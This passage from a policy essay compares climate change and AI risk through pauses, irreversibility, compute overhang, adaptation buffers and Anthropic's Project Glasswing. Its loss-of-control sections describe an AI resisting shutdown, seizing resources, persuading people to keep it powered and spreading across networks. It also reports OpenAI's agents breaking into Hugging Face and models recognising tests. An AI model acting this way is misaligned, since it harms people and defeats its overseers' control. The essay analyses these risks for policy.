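The delay calculation also assumed that the system waiting for launch stays the same, but developers keep building stronger ones. If research cuts the risk at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year while new abilities raise it at 30 percent, a 10 percent risk grows to 12.2 percent in two years. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same problem of how alignment can keep up when models help to build their successors. Automating alignment research could help, but developers would automate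 capability research at the same time, and capability results are easier to score. A pause in capability is worth more than a delay in release because it keeps systems from getting stronger while researchers work on the risk.

### Why misuse is harder to remove

Solving misalignment would not prevent misuse, since a model that did exactly what its user wanted would also be very useful to criminals. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classed as Critical for cyber security, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. To limit misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse some requests, uses filters to check requests and answers, and later searches for signs of abuse.

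Research has improved these protections, and OpenAI found Astra much harder to trick into harmful answers than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the protections are a little like solar geoengineering, in that they offset a danger without removing it and someone has to keep them running. If a thief copied the parameters and retrained the model to stop refusing, the danger would return at once. Leaving dangerous material out of training comes closer to removing the danger, but it also removes some knowledge that defenders and doctors want.

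### Paying for time and research

These points strengthen the precautionary argument more than any other, at least for misalignment. If the world delays cutting emissions until technology improves, it adds about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year to the problem. Delaying more capable AI causes no such buildup, and researchers can use the time to reduce the danger itself. The argument therefore supports a pause more strongly when the pause includes a research plan.

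The tail argument depends on whether spending reduces the odds of the worst outcomes. A dollar spent on clean energy has a modest effect that people can estimate, while a dollar spent on alignment might do far more or nothing at all. It therefore makes sense to increase alignment funding in steps and to spend part of it on finding out which methods work. Otherwise society could spend Jones's 1 percent without learning whether it should have spent nothing.

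The externality argument also applies to safety research. A method that one developer pays for can protect everyone, so companies will probably do too little of this research even if they fear a catastrophe. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund it. Such a tax would be meant to raise money, so it would not need to match the harm from each chip, which nobody can calculate.

The budget argument gets weaker because successful research would change how much danger comes with a given capability, making any fixed allowance out of date. The portfolio argument supports a different balance for each of the two branches of AI risk. Research aimed at the source deserves a large share of the money for misalignment, while misuse needs more spending on defences because the dangerous ability will often remain.

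## What can be undone afterwards?

Research can reduce a danger before it does harm, but some harm may be permanent. If everyone stopped burning fossil fuels and training AI models tomorrow, the planet would stay about as warm as it is now for centuries. Much of what makes AI dangerous would wear out, or people could switch it off, as long as they still controlled it.

### Why temperatures would stay level

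Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, used climate models to project what would happen up to the year 3000 if emissions stopped. The oceans and plants would keep absorbing CO2, but seawater chemistry limits how much the oceans can hold. After a thousand years, about a fifth of all the CO2 people had emitted would still be in the air. About half of the CO2 people emit is in the air while emissions continue, so roughly 40 percent of the increase in concentration would remain.

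Temperature would barely fall, because two slow changes offset each other. As CO2 declines, the air traps less heat, which cools the surface. But the oceans, which have limited the warming by absorbing heat, absorb less as they warm up. Both changes depend on how quickly the deep ocean mixes with the water above it, so they happen at similar speeds.

Suppose CO2 peaked at 800 parts per million, almost twice today's level, and emissions then stopped. If doubling CO2 causes 3 °C of warming, this level would eventually warm the planet by about 4.5 °C. Because the oceans warm slowly, only 50 to 60 percent of that warming, or 2.3 to 2.7 °C, would have happened by the time of the peak. A thousand years later, CO2 would have fallen to about 500 parts per million. That level eventually causes 2.5 °C of warming, nearly all of which would have happened by then.

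In every case that Solomon and colleagues modelled, the temperature stayed within about half a degree of its level when emissions stopped. Andrew MacDougall and colleagues found similar results in 2020 when they compared 18 models. The average change in the 50 years after emissions stop was −0.07 °C, with individual models ranging from a fall of 0.36 °C to a rise of 0.29 °C. Scientists therefore usually assume no further warming after emissions stop when they calculate a carbon budget.

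The other pollutants from human activity would affect temperatures over the next few decades. Reflective particles from burning fuel would wash out of the air within weeks, warming the planet, while most of the extra methane would disappear within a few decades, cooling it.

### What is easiest and hardest to get back

The table ranks four kinds of climate damage, starting with the easiest to reverse.

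| What changes | After emissions stop | What it would take to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | Stays roughly level for centuries | Removing CO2 from the air |
| Sea level | Keeps rising for centuries | Centuries of lower temperatures |
| Ice sheets | May keep shrinking for thousands of years | Cooling almost to the pre-industrial temperature, then thousands of years of snowfall |
| Extinct species | Stay extinct | No known method |

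Rainfall mostly follows temperature. Solomon and colleagues estimated that 2 °C of warming would reduce dry-season rainfall by about 20 percent in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia. These reductions would last as long as the warming. By comparison, rainfall during the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s fell by about 10 percent for one or two decades.

Seawater expands as it warms, which eventually raises sea level by 0.2 to 0.6 metres per degree of warming, not counting melted ice. Because ice sheets have the hysteresis described earlier, cooling the planet back to the temperature at which one began to collapse would not be enough to restore it.

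The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent that lived on a single low island off northern Australia, is already extinct. Scientists searched for it in 2014 and found none, after seawater had repeatedly washed over the island and killed most of the plants it ate. Many biologists consider it the first mammal that human-caused climate change drove to extinction.

Solomon and colleagues drew a lesson for policy from the fact that cutting CO2 emissions only stops further warming. If the damage turns out to be bad, cutting emissions then won't reverse the warming that caused it, so a slow problem can be riskier than people sometimes assume.

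### Taking CO2 back out

People can also remove CO2 from the air, but far more slowly than they emit it. Steve Smith and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and restoring forests. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 out of the air, account for about 1.3 million tonnes of that.

Cooling the planet by a tenth of a degree would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes. The newer methods would take about 170,000 years to do this at about 1.3 million tonnes a year. At $500 a tonne, a plausible current price for capture by machine, it would cost about $110 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output. Forests are much cheaper, but they need a lot of land and release their carbon if they burn.

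Many plans for meeting the 1.5 °C limit rely on overshoot: passing the limit, then removing enough CO2 to come back below it. In 2024 Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues warned against overconfidence in these plans. If the climate proved more sensitive than expected, the world might need to remove several hundred billion tonnes of CO2. Even if the average temperature fell again, the sea would keep rising, and some species and regional climates would not recover. The same year, Tessa Möller and colleagues found that the chance of triggering tipping points grows with every tenth of a degree of overshoot, and faster above 2 °C.

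### What would remain if AI development stopped

The research would remain, because papers and code that explain how to train powerful models are on computers all over the world, and nobody could delete every copy. But practical skill can fade. In the 2000s, American engineers struggled for years to reproduce a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, because the original factory was gone, the records were poor and most of the people who had made it had left.

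Copied model parameters would also remain. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw access in a day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't do this once other people have the parameters. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week, someone had leaked the parameters, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove the copies people had already made. A copied model doesn't decay as CO2 does, although it doesn't get better unless somebody works on it.

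Chips would not last nearly as long. Large cloud companies usually write off their servers over about five or six years. If a tenth of all AI chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in under seven years. But factories would keep making chips unless the stop covered them too.

The longer people used AI, the harder it would be to stop depending on it. Harvard's Ash Center notes that companies often build a new technology into infrastructure and working routines before it is ready, to make it hard to remove later. Some investors and businesses already depend on AI's continued growth. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls building AI data centres the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and links roughly 40 percent of the stock market to AI.

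Apart from this dependence, what AI leaves behind is easier to deal with than CO2 because a model does nothing unless someone runs it on a working chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "pause button" for large training runs that would combine technical limits, chip tracking and legal powers. It argues that credible points of control already exist, though governments would have to agree to use them.

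### Would a pause make the restart faster?

A stop might also be temporary. Many people worry about a compute overhang, where chips and methods keep improving while developers wait, so that AI advances very quickly once the stop ends. Researchers would then have less time to study each new level of ability than if progress had been steady.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Against argument from overhang risk* gave an example of a three-year pause. If Nvidia released three generations of chips in that time, each four times as good, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing. If algorithms improved as much, the gain would be 4,096-fold, and if the largest budgets also doubled every year, it would be about 32,000-fold. This estimate is too high, because Nvidia has usually taken about two years to release a new generation of graphics cards. If chips improve fourfold every two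 years, algorithms improve threefold every year and budgets double every year, the total gain is about 1,700-fold, which would still be an enormous jump if it came all at once.

The post argues that it wouldn't. Developers are major customers for AI chips, so a pause would reduce investment in better ones, and fewer people would enter the field. Some commenters replied that Nvidia would still sell chips for video games and for running existing models, and that research on algorithms would continue if governments capped only the largest training runs. They seem right about a narrow cap, but much less so about a pause that also covers chip production.

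How much methods would improve during a pause depends on how strict it is. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests that caps on computing would slow the search for better methods only if they were 10 to 100 times lower than the amount used to train frontier models in 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats progress in algorithms as dependent on computing for experiments. In its model, if computing grew only as fast as OpenAI then forecast, AI that succeeds at half of month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that AI doesn't speed up its own development. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has also grown faster since then, so these dates are probably outdated. But the result still suggests that a shortage of chips can slow progress in methods.

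There are few historical examples of an overhang, in which an outside cause pauses a technology's progress and rapid catching up follows. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963, then rose very quickly for two years after drivers fitted cars with jet engines developed for aircraft. Even then, it didn't quite return to its earlier trend.

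The navies between the two world wars might be a better example. Treaties limited the size of fleets until Japan withdrew in the 1930s, and countries then built warships very quickly. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a discussion of the AI Impacts article, raised this case, and one commenter thought an AI pause could break down in the same way. But countries would have built more warships anyway as war approached.

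AI Impacts suggests that overhangs are rare because governments seldom lift bans completely. In 1974 scientists agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Guidelines soon replaced the ban, and the rules are still stricter than they were before it. Another AI Impacts article, *Cruxes for overhang*, adds that developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, so they couldn't easily jump to the size they would otherwise have reached. It recommends raising a cap gradually instead of removing it on a set date.

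Even a fast restart might not add danger. In Gan's model, danger comes partly from each month that a dangerous system exists and partly from each step up in ability. A developer that restarts with more computing power spends fewer months at the most dangerous levels. If the pause begins before about month 13 of the 18-month scenario, this reduces danger by more than the wait increases it. But the result assumes that a given step is equally dangerous at any speed. If doubling the speed quadrupled the monthly danger from those steps, they would take half as long but be twice as dangerous in total, and a fast restart could make things worse.

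A developer that pauses alone can lose its lead. In the *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) model, a rival six months behind overtakes it after about 12 months, whether development without a pause would have taken 18 months or 36. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic argued similarly in June that one company's pause would change who leads the field without giving the world the deliberation it needs. Anthropic wants several leading companies in different countries to stop together and to be able to check that the others have stopped.

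### A sudden loss of control

The thought experiment assumes that people can still decide to stop. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways they could lose that ability. In the *decisive* version, an extremely capable AI system abruptly kills everyone or does damage from which humanity can't recover. It could do this while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, if it worked out that people might switch it off or that it needed the resources they live on.

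Losing control of AI would be less reversible than warming in an important respect. After severe warming, people could still cut emissions, move cities and remove CO2, but after losing control of AI they might be unable to correct anything.

There are several reasons to doubt this will happen. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the project's own research, which disputes that AI that improves its own software would become autonomous and all-powerful. A system that escaped control would also need electricity and replacement chips, which now depend on the work of many people. OpenAI contained its agents after the attack on Hugging Face.

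These reasons make a permanent takeover by anything like today's systems very unlikely, but they are weaker for more capable future systems. Those systems might persuade or pay people to keep the power on, or control robots that do the work. Even a system that failed within a few years because its chips wore out could kill a great many people first.

### A gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control gradually. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI systems did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to keep people prosperous, educated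 or free.

The effects could reinforce one another. Companies that replaced their workers with AI would grow richer and could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A government could tax them and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for their living, while the government depended less on them. Officials who refused to use AI might lose out to rival countries that used it. All of this could happen without any AI system planning it or disobeying an instruction.

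Oil states provide some evidence for this mechanism. Governments that get most of their money from oil often answer less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Norway is an exception, which suggests that strong democratic institutions can survive such a change if they exist before the money arrives.

Kasirzadeh describes a different slow route, which she calls *accumulative*. Manipulation, cyber attacks, surveillance, job losses and other smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have withstood causes a collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had made the related argument, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, that existing AI could raise the risk from other dangers, for instance by making conflict between great powers more likely. In Kasirzadeh's account society breaks down, whereas the economy that Kulveit and colleagues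 describe might keep growing while people lose their say in it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual accounts include feedbacks that worsen the harm but leave out those that would slow or reverse it. He expects people who lose work or influence to organise against AI. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. He also thinks the European Union, China and the United States will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so the same loss of influence is unlikely to happen everywhere at once.

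His objection makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but resistance can fail. The Luddites didn't stop the machines, and Kulveit and colleagues think governments could use AI to predict and suppress protests. People would probably have the best chance of reversing the trend early on, while strikes still cost employers money and governments still need tax from wages.

### What irreversibility does to the borrowed arguments

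Each additional tenth of a degree of warming does more damage, so stopping emissions is worthwhile at any point, even though some losses are already permanent. An AI catastrophe might have no such intermediate levels of damage once people had lost control. Before that point, people can undo much more than they can with CO2, by withdrawing a model or turning off the chips it runs on.

The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens the precautionary argument, especially for acting early. Suppose an AI system would bring 10 units of benefit if safe, 1 of them in the first year, but has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If the harm would be permanent and amount to 100 units, releasing the system now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1. If a year of tests would show whether it is dangerous, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. But if people could switch off a dangerous system after only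 5 units of harm, releasing it now would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5, slightly more than waiting.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when a step can't be undone and better information is on its way, it is worth giving something up to keep the choice open. Anthropic used similar reasoning in a June statement. According to the Internet Governance Project, the company said the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced systems so that society and alignment research could catch up. The case for waiting is much weaker if tests can't reveal the danger, which is a serious concern when models may recognise that they are being tested.

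A pause could also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives examples of bans that governments may never lift, such as those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. A permanent ban on advanced AI could lead to many deaths if it prevented new medicines. But later generations could still reverse a ban, unlike extinction.

The precautionary argument is strongest for irreversible steps. A developer that wants to share a powerful model could first sell access, which it can withdraw, and publish the parameters only after a long period of use, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

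Irreversibility also strengthens the tail argument, since the harm from a permanent loss keeps adding up. It doesn't support the budget argument, because a country that exceeds its carbon budget can in principle remove some CO2 later, while a developer that caused a permanent loss of control could not undo the loss.

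## Can societies adapt instead of preventing?

When people can't prevent or undo a harm, they may still be able to reduce it. Bangladesh, for example, can build shelters to protect people from cyclones. Adaptation like this already saves many lives from extreme weather. It could also limit much of the damage from AI misuse if defenders get enough time, but it offers very little protection against loss of control of AI.

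### Three costs that move together

Climate change costs a society money and welfare in three ways:

total cost = mitigation + adaptation + remaining damage

Allowing each extra degree of warming saves money on mitigation but raises the costs of adaptation and of the damage that remains. Suppose that without adaptation the damage, in some unit of money, is 10 times the square of the warming in °C, so 40 at 2 °C and 160 at 4 °C. Suppose also that spending an amount a on adaptation divides the damage by 1 + a/10, so the first units spent reduce damage the most. The table shows the best amount of adaptation at each level of warming, with invented mitigation costs.

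| Warming | Mitigation | Adaptation | Remaining damage | Total | Total without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 °C | 12 | 20 | 30 | 62 | 102 |
| 4 °C | 0 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 160 |

In the simplest form of the portfolio argument, a society that does nothing loses 160. Either mitigation or adaptation alone brings the total down to 70, and the two together bring it to 60.

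Adaptation also makes mitigation look less urgent. Warming of 4 °C instead of 2 °C costs this society an extra 90 without adaptation, but only an extra 10 with it. Some early campaigners disliked talk of adaptation for this reason, and Al Gore called it "a kind of laziness" in 1992. The example assumes adaptation still works at 4 °C, which may not be true.

### Soft and hard limits

The IPCC's 2022 report on climate impacts described two kinds of limits to adaptation. At a soft limit, ways to avoid an intolerable risk may exist, but people can't currently use them, often because they lack money. Many small farmers who can't afford irrigation are in this position. At a hard limit, no adaptation can avoid the risk. The IPCC judged that some warm-water coral reefs had already reached hard limits.

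Below those limits, adaptation can work very well. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed about 3,400 there in 2007, after the country had built shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings. Differences between the storms can't explain a gap this large. In Europe, Elisa Gallo and colleagues estimated that heat killed about 47,700 people in 2023, and that the toll would have been 80 percent higher if people had been as vulnerable as they were at the start of the century. This implies that lower vulnerability saved roughly 38,000 lives that year.

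Lack of money is the most common soft limit. According to United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) figures in Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026), developing countries need $305 billion a year for adaptation. They received $28.2 billion from developed countries in 2024, only $1 billion more than the year before. They also spend about $50 billion a year of their own public money, according to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026). Even if rich countries tripled their funding by 2035, it would cover only 20 to 29 percent of the need.

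Some adaptation spending achieves little. UNEP examined 111 investments and found that only 15 had a strong adaptation rationale. The New Indian Express' *World ‘running empty’ on climate finance promise* (2025) says that only 12 percent of what countries report about adaptation covers its effect on resilience. UNEP's estimate that every $1 spent on coastal protection prevents $14 of damage, quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Developing nations at risk as climate adaptation finance lags* (2025), may therefore hold for good sea walls but not for adaptation in general.

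Governments have underspent on adapting to climate change even though scientists had described the danger for decades. They would have to pay for defences against AI with far less warning and much weaker evidence.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explicitly borrows the idea of adaptation from climate policy. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. A society can avoid harmful uses by making them harder or more costly, defend against them so that fewer succeed, and remedy the damage from those that do.

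For attacks on a power grid, police cooperation and better detection of intruders help with avoidance, AI tools that find and fix flaws help with defence, and backup generators and restart drills are remedies. If criminals make 10 attempts a year, a fifth succeed, and each success does $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. Halving the attempts, the success rate and the damage per successful attack would cut that loss to $250 million. The real gain would be smaller, because attackers change their methods when defences change.

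Bernardi and colleagues think controls on the AI systems themselves will get harder to maintain as costs fall. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Controls also block useful work along with harmful work, and a society with good defences can more safely let people use more capable systems.

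In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further and argue that governments should invest mainly in resilience. When self-spreading worms appeared on the internet, people responded by paying researchers to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at patching, rather than by restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have.

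Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is strongest on bioweapons, where an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill after getting advice from an AI system. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which helps whether or not AI is involved. Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments prefer to restrict AI companies. Resilience needs laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can order a restriction alone.

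But the historical examples they cite are all harms that society survived. They admit that early internet attackers did serious damage before defences improved, and a similar delay in defending against engineered pathogens could kill a great many people.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, coined the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a leading model and its spread to everyone. The cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so she thinks a permanent ban on access would need ever more surveillance and would still fail. A delay of a year or two is easier to achieve and gives defenders time they need.

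Developers can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting an ability before any model has it. If they forecast it three months before it appears and it then takes four months to spread, defenders have seven months to prepare. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Open-weight models largely determine when the buffer ends, because nobody can withdraw them. Epoch AI (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in overall ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones and puts their lag in cyber security at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*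 put the cyber lag of a newer model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

The lag could be longer than these figures suggest. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI's simulated networks also had no defenders. But a thief who copied a leading model's parameters would end the buffer at once.

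### What fits into four to seven months

The table compares the buffer with the time that some defences take.

| Defence | Time |
|---|---|
| Writing a fix for one serious software flaw | about 2 weeks |
| Half of organisations installing the fix | about 8 more weeks |
| Nearly all of them installing it | more than a year |
| Target for a vaccine against a new pandemic disease | 100 days |
| First fully tested Covid-19 vaccine approved in the West | about 11 months |

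The two-week average comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and covers serious flaws that Anthropic's own model found. The installation times come from Verizon's 2024 data breach report, which covered flaws that attackers were known to be using. Organisations took 55 days to fix half of them, and about 8 percent were still open after a year.

A well-run company can patch a single software flaw within a four-month buffer, but a slow one can't. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, 59 days after Microsoft released a fix.

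Suppose leading AI models find software flaws as soon as they are able to, and attackers gain the same ability four months later. A company that fixes every flaw within two months stays ahead of the attackers. A hospital that takes a year always has eight months' worth of flaws that attackers can find, and this doesn't improve when the next model arrives. For such a hospital, the length of the buffer matters less than how quickly it fixes flaws.

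Publishing a fix can also shorten the buffer, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that this used to take skilled people far longer, and that most attacks already target known flaws that companies haven't patched. Security teams often delay a patch because they have to test it and may have to shut a system down to install it. In October, Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could do the attacker's work too.

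The 100-day vaccine target, which the Group of Seven governments backed in 2021, starts when scientists identify a new disease, but an attack with an AI-designed pathogen would probably come after the buffer had ended. Governments would therefore have to use the buffer to prepare factories, stockpiles and disease monitoring for a pathogen they couldn't yet name. Meeting the target wouldn't be enough on its own. If 100 people were infected at the start and cases doubled every week, there would be about 2 million cases after 100 days, compared with about 14,000 if masks and early detection slowed the doubling to every two weeks.

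### Using restricted access to prepare defenders

Anthropic tried to use the buffer in 2026. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model for cyber security at the time. It kept the model from the public so that these partners could repair important software first.

The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

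Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, Anthropic counted 37,966 findings, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It had made 7,349 public and marked 217, about 0.6 percent of the total, as fixed. Since September, the project had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

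These numbers probably make the project look worse than it was. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and the public ledger where Anthropic records its findings seems to miss some fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes in September, when the ledger listed 202. Many findings also don't need an urgent fix. The model rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

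The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld too much for outsiders to judge. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he disputes that the model is better than others at finding flaws and asks why almost none of the flaws had been patched. The most likely reason is a shortage of people to fix them. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* cites a report in which 11 of 23 critical open-source projects had only one or two maintainers. Companies that fix their own code move much faster. In three weeks, customers used a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws.

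Seven months is also the top of AISI's range for the lag, so the buffer that began in April was probably nearly over by November. Large software companies had used it well, but open-source maintainers had mostly received longer lists of work, and hospitals and schools had received little directly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and deploying the patches, the stages where the delay occurs.

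### AI on the defenders' side

AI can speed up defence too. The 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. They found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 61 percent. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 that people should deliberately speed up technologies that favour defence.

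Open-weight models can also help. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

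Papadatos's point fits the timings above. If AI cut the time to write a fix from two weeks to one day, the time until half of organisations had installed it would fall only from 69 days to 56. Similarly, in 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, then spent most of the year on trials and manufacturing. AI speeds up defence a great deal where finding or designing something is the slow step. Where other steps are slower, governments and companies have to pay for staff, testing and spare equipment, as they do for sea walls.

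### Harms with nobody left to adapt

Societies can adapt only if there are survivors, the hazard develops more slowly than people can respond, and people still run their institutions. AI misuse usually meets these conditions, although a pandemic might spread too fast for societies to respond.

Loss of control might meet none of the conditions for adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automated decisions in important fields until the systems have earned trust, requiring human approval for other decisions, and letting agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers much as competition authorities break up monopolies. The first two measures would make loss of control less likely, so they are closer to climate mitigation than to adaptation. The third works only if AI systems still obey courts and officials. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms could become permanent if nobody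 curbs them early, and Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover.

Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because an AI system trying to spread to other computers would have to get through the same networks that defenders are patching against criminals. With good security, backups and a quick response, defenders could contain small failures, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. These measures would give little protection against a system much better at hacking than the defenders, and no later response would be possible after a permanent loss of control. Such a loss would be a hard limit to adaptation in the IPCC's sense, unlike the soft limit facing a hospital with unpatched systems.

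### Where the portfolio argument holds

The portfolio argument holds well for cyber attacks, because each patched system reduces the damage and people can usually repair what attackers break. Delaying model releases and spending on defences support each other here, since the delay is worth little unless someone uses it to strengthen defences. The argument also holds for engineered pathogens, but prevention should get a larger share of the effort, because a vaccine cannot reverse the deaths that happen before it arrives.

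The argument for adaptation applies to a gradual loss of influence to AI only early on, while workers and voters can still change the rules. It mostly fails for a sudden loss of control. In the climate example, spending more on adaptation reduced the damage. If no spending after a loss of control can do that, the best plan is to spend nearly everything on prevention.

The externality argument also applies to adaptation. Frontier developers' models create much of the new checking and patching work, which volunteers and hospitals do. Charging developers for part of that work would be easier than pricing the risk of a catastrophe, because people can count the hours and the bills.

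## What have people who compared the two risks directly concluded?

Few researchers have compared climate change and AI directly, and those who have disagree about which is worse. They often mean different things by "worse". One asks which problem is harder to govern, another which is more likely to end humanity, and a third which is killing people today.

### Eight attributes

Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, compares the two risks on eight attributes that affect how governments can manage them. He finds that climate change might be the harder long-term problem, because it involves a clearer conflict between the interests of people alive now and those of later generations. He also thinks either risk could cause irreversible changes, through climate tipping points or misaligned advanced AI. He recommends precaution for both.

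The table applies Ojanen's eight attributes to the evidence from the earlier sections. The judgments in the last column come from that evidence and are not his.

| Attribute | Climate change | AI | Harder for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific certainty | Settled cause, sensitivity very likely 2 to 5 °C | Experts' odds run from about 0 to 70 percent | AI |
| Spatiality | Billions of emitters in every country | A few developers in a few countries | Climate |
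| Temporality | Harm over decades and centuries | Harm possible within years | Depends on the forecast |
| Linearity | Warming nearly proportional to emissions | No known ratio, possible runaway feedback | AI |
| Path dependence | CO2 stays in the air for centuries | Reversible until people lose control | AI, in the worst case |
| Accountability | Responsibility spread very widely | Usually an identifiable developer | Climate |
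| Capacity to address | Cheap solar power and batteries | No proven way to align very capable systems | AI |
| Cost | Rebuilding most of the energy system | Cheap research, but a long pause would delay benefits | Climate |

Adding up the last column would prove little, because one attribute can outweigh the rest. Ojanen's conclusion depends on the conflict between generations, and he is probably right about that, since an AI catastrophe in the 2030s would harm people who can vote now. But if AI arrives that soon, governments also have much less time to agree. They could therefore fail to solve the AI problem in time even if it is easier to care about than climate change.

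*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 post on the blog Second Thoughts, reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. It gives five reasons why AI safety is harder than climate change. Warming is easier to measure than AI's abilities or risks. Progress on AI safety is hard to see because success often means another year without a disaster, whereas anyone can see a new wind farm. Clean energy can win customers on price, which safe AI probably won't. AI also moves faster, and its worst case is human extinction.

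The post also gives three reasons why AI safety is easier. It costs far less than replacing the world's energy system. Red tape slows dangerous AI, but in climate policy it now mostly slows clean energy projects. And many people in the AI industry admit there is a problem, which few in the fossil-fuel industry did for much of the history of climate campaigning.

Some of this has not held up. The post predicted that disruption over the next few years would resemble problems society already knew how to handle, and that the serious risks would come later. Three years later, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. The claim about price is also too pessimistic when applied to misalignment, since customers want systems that do what they intend.

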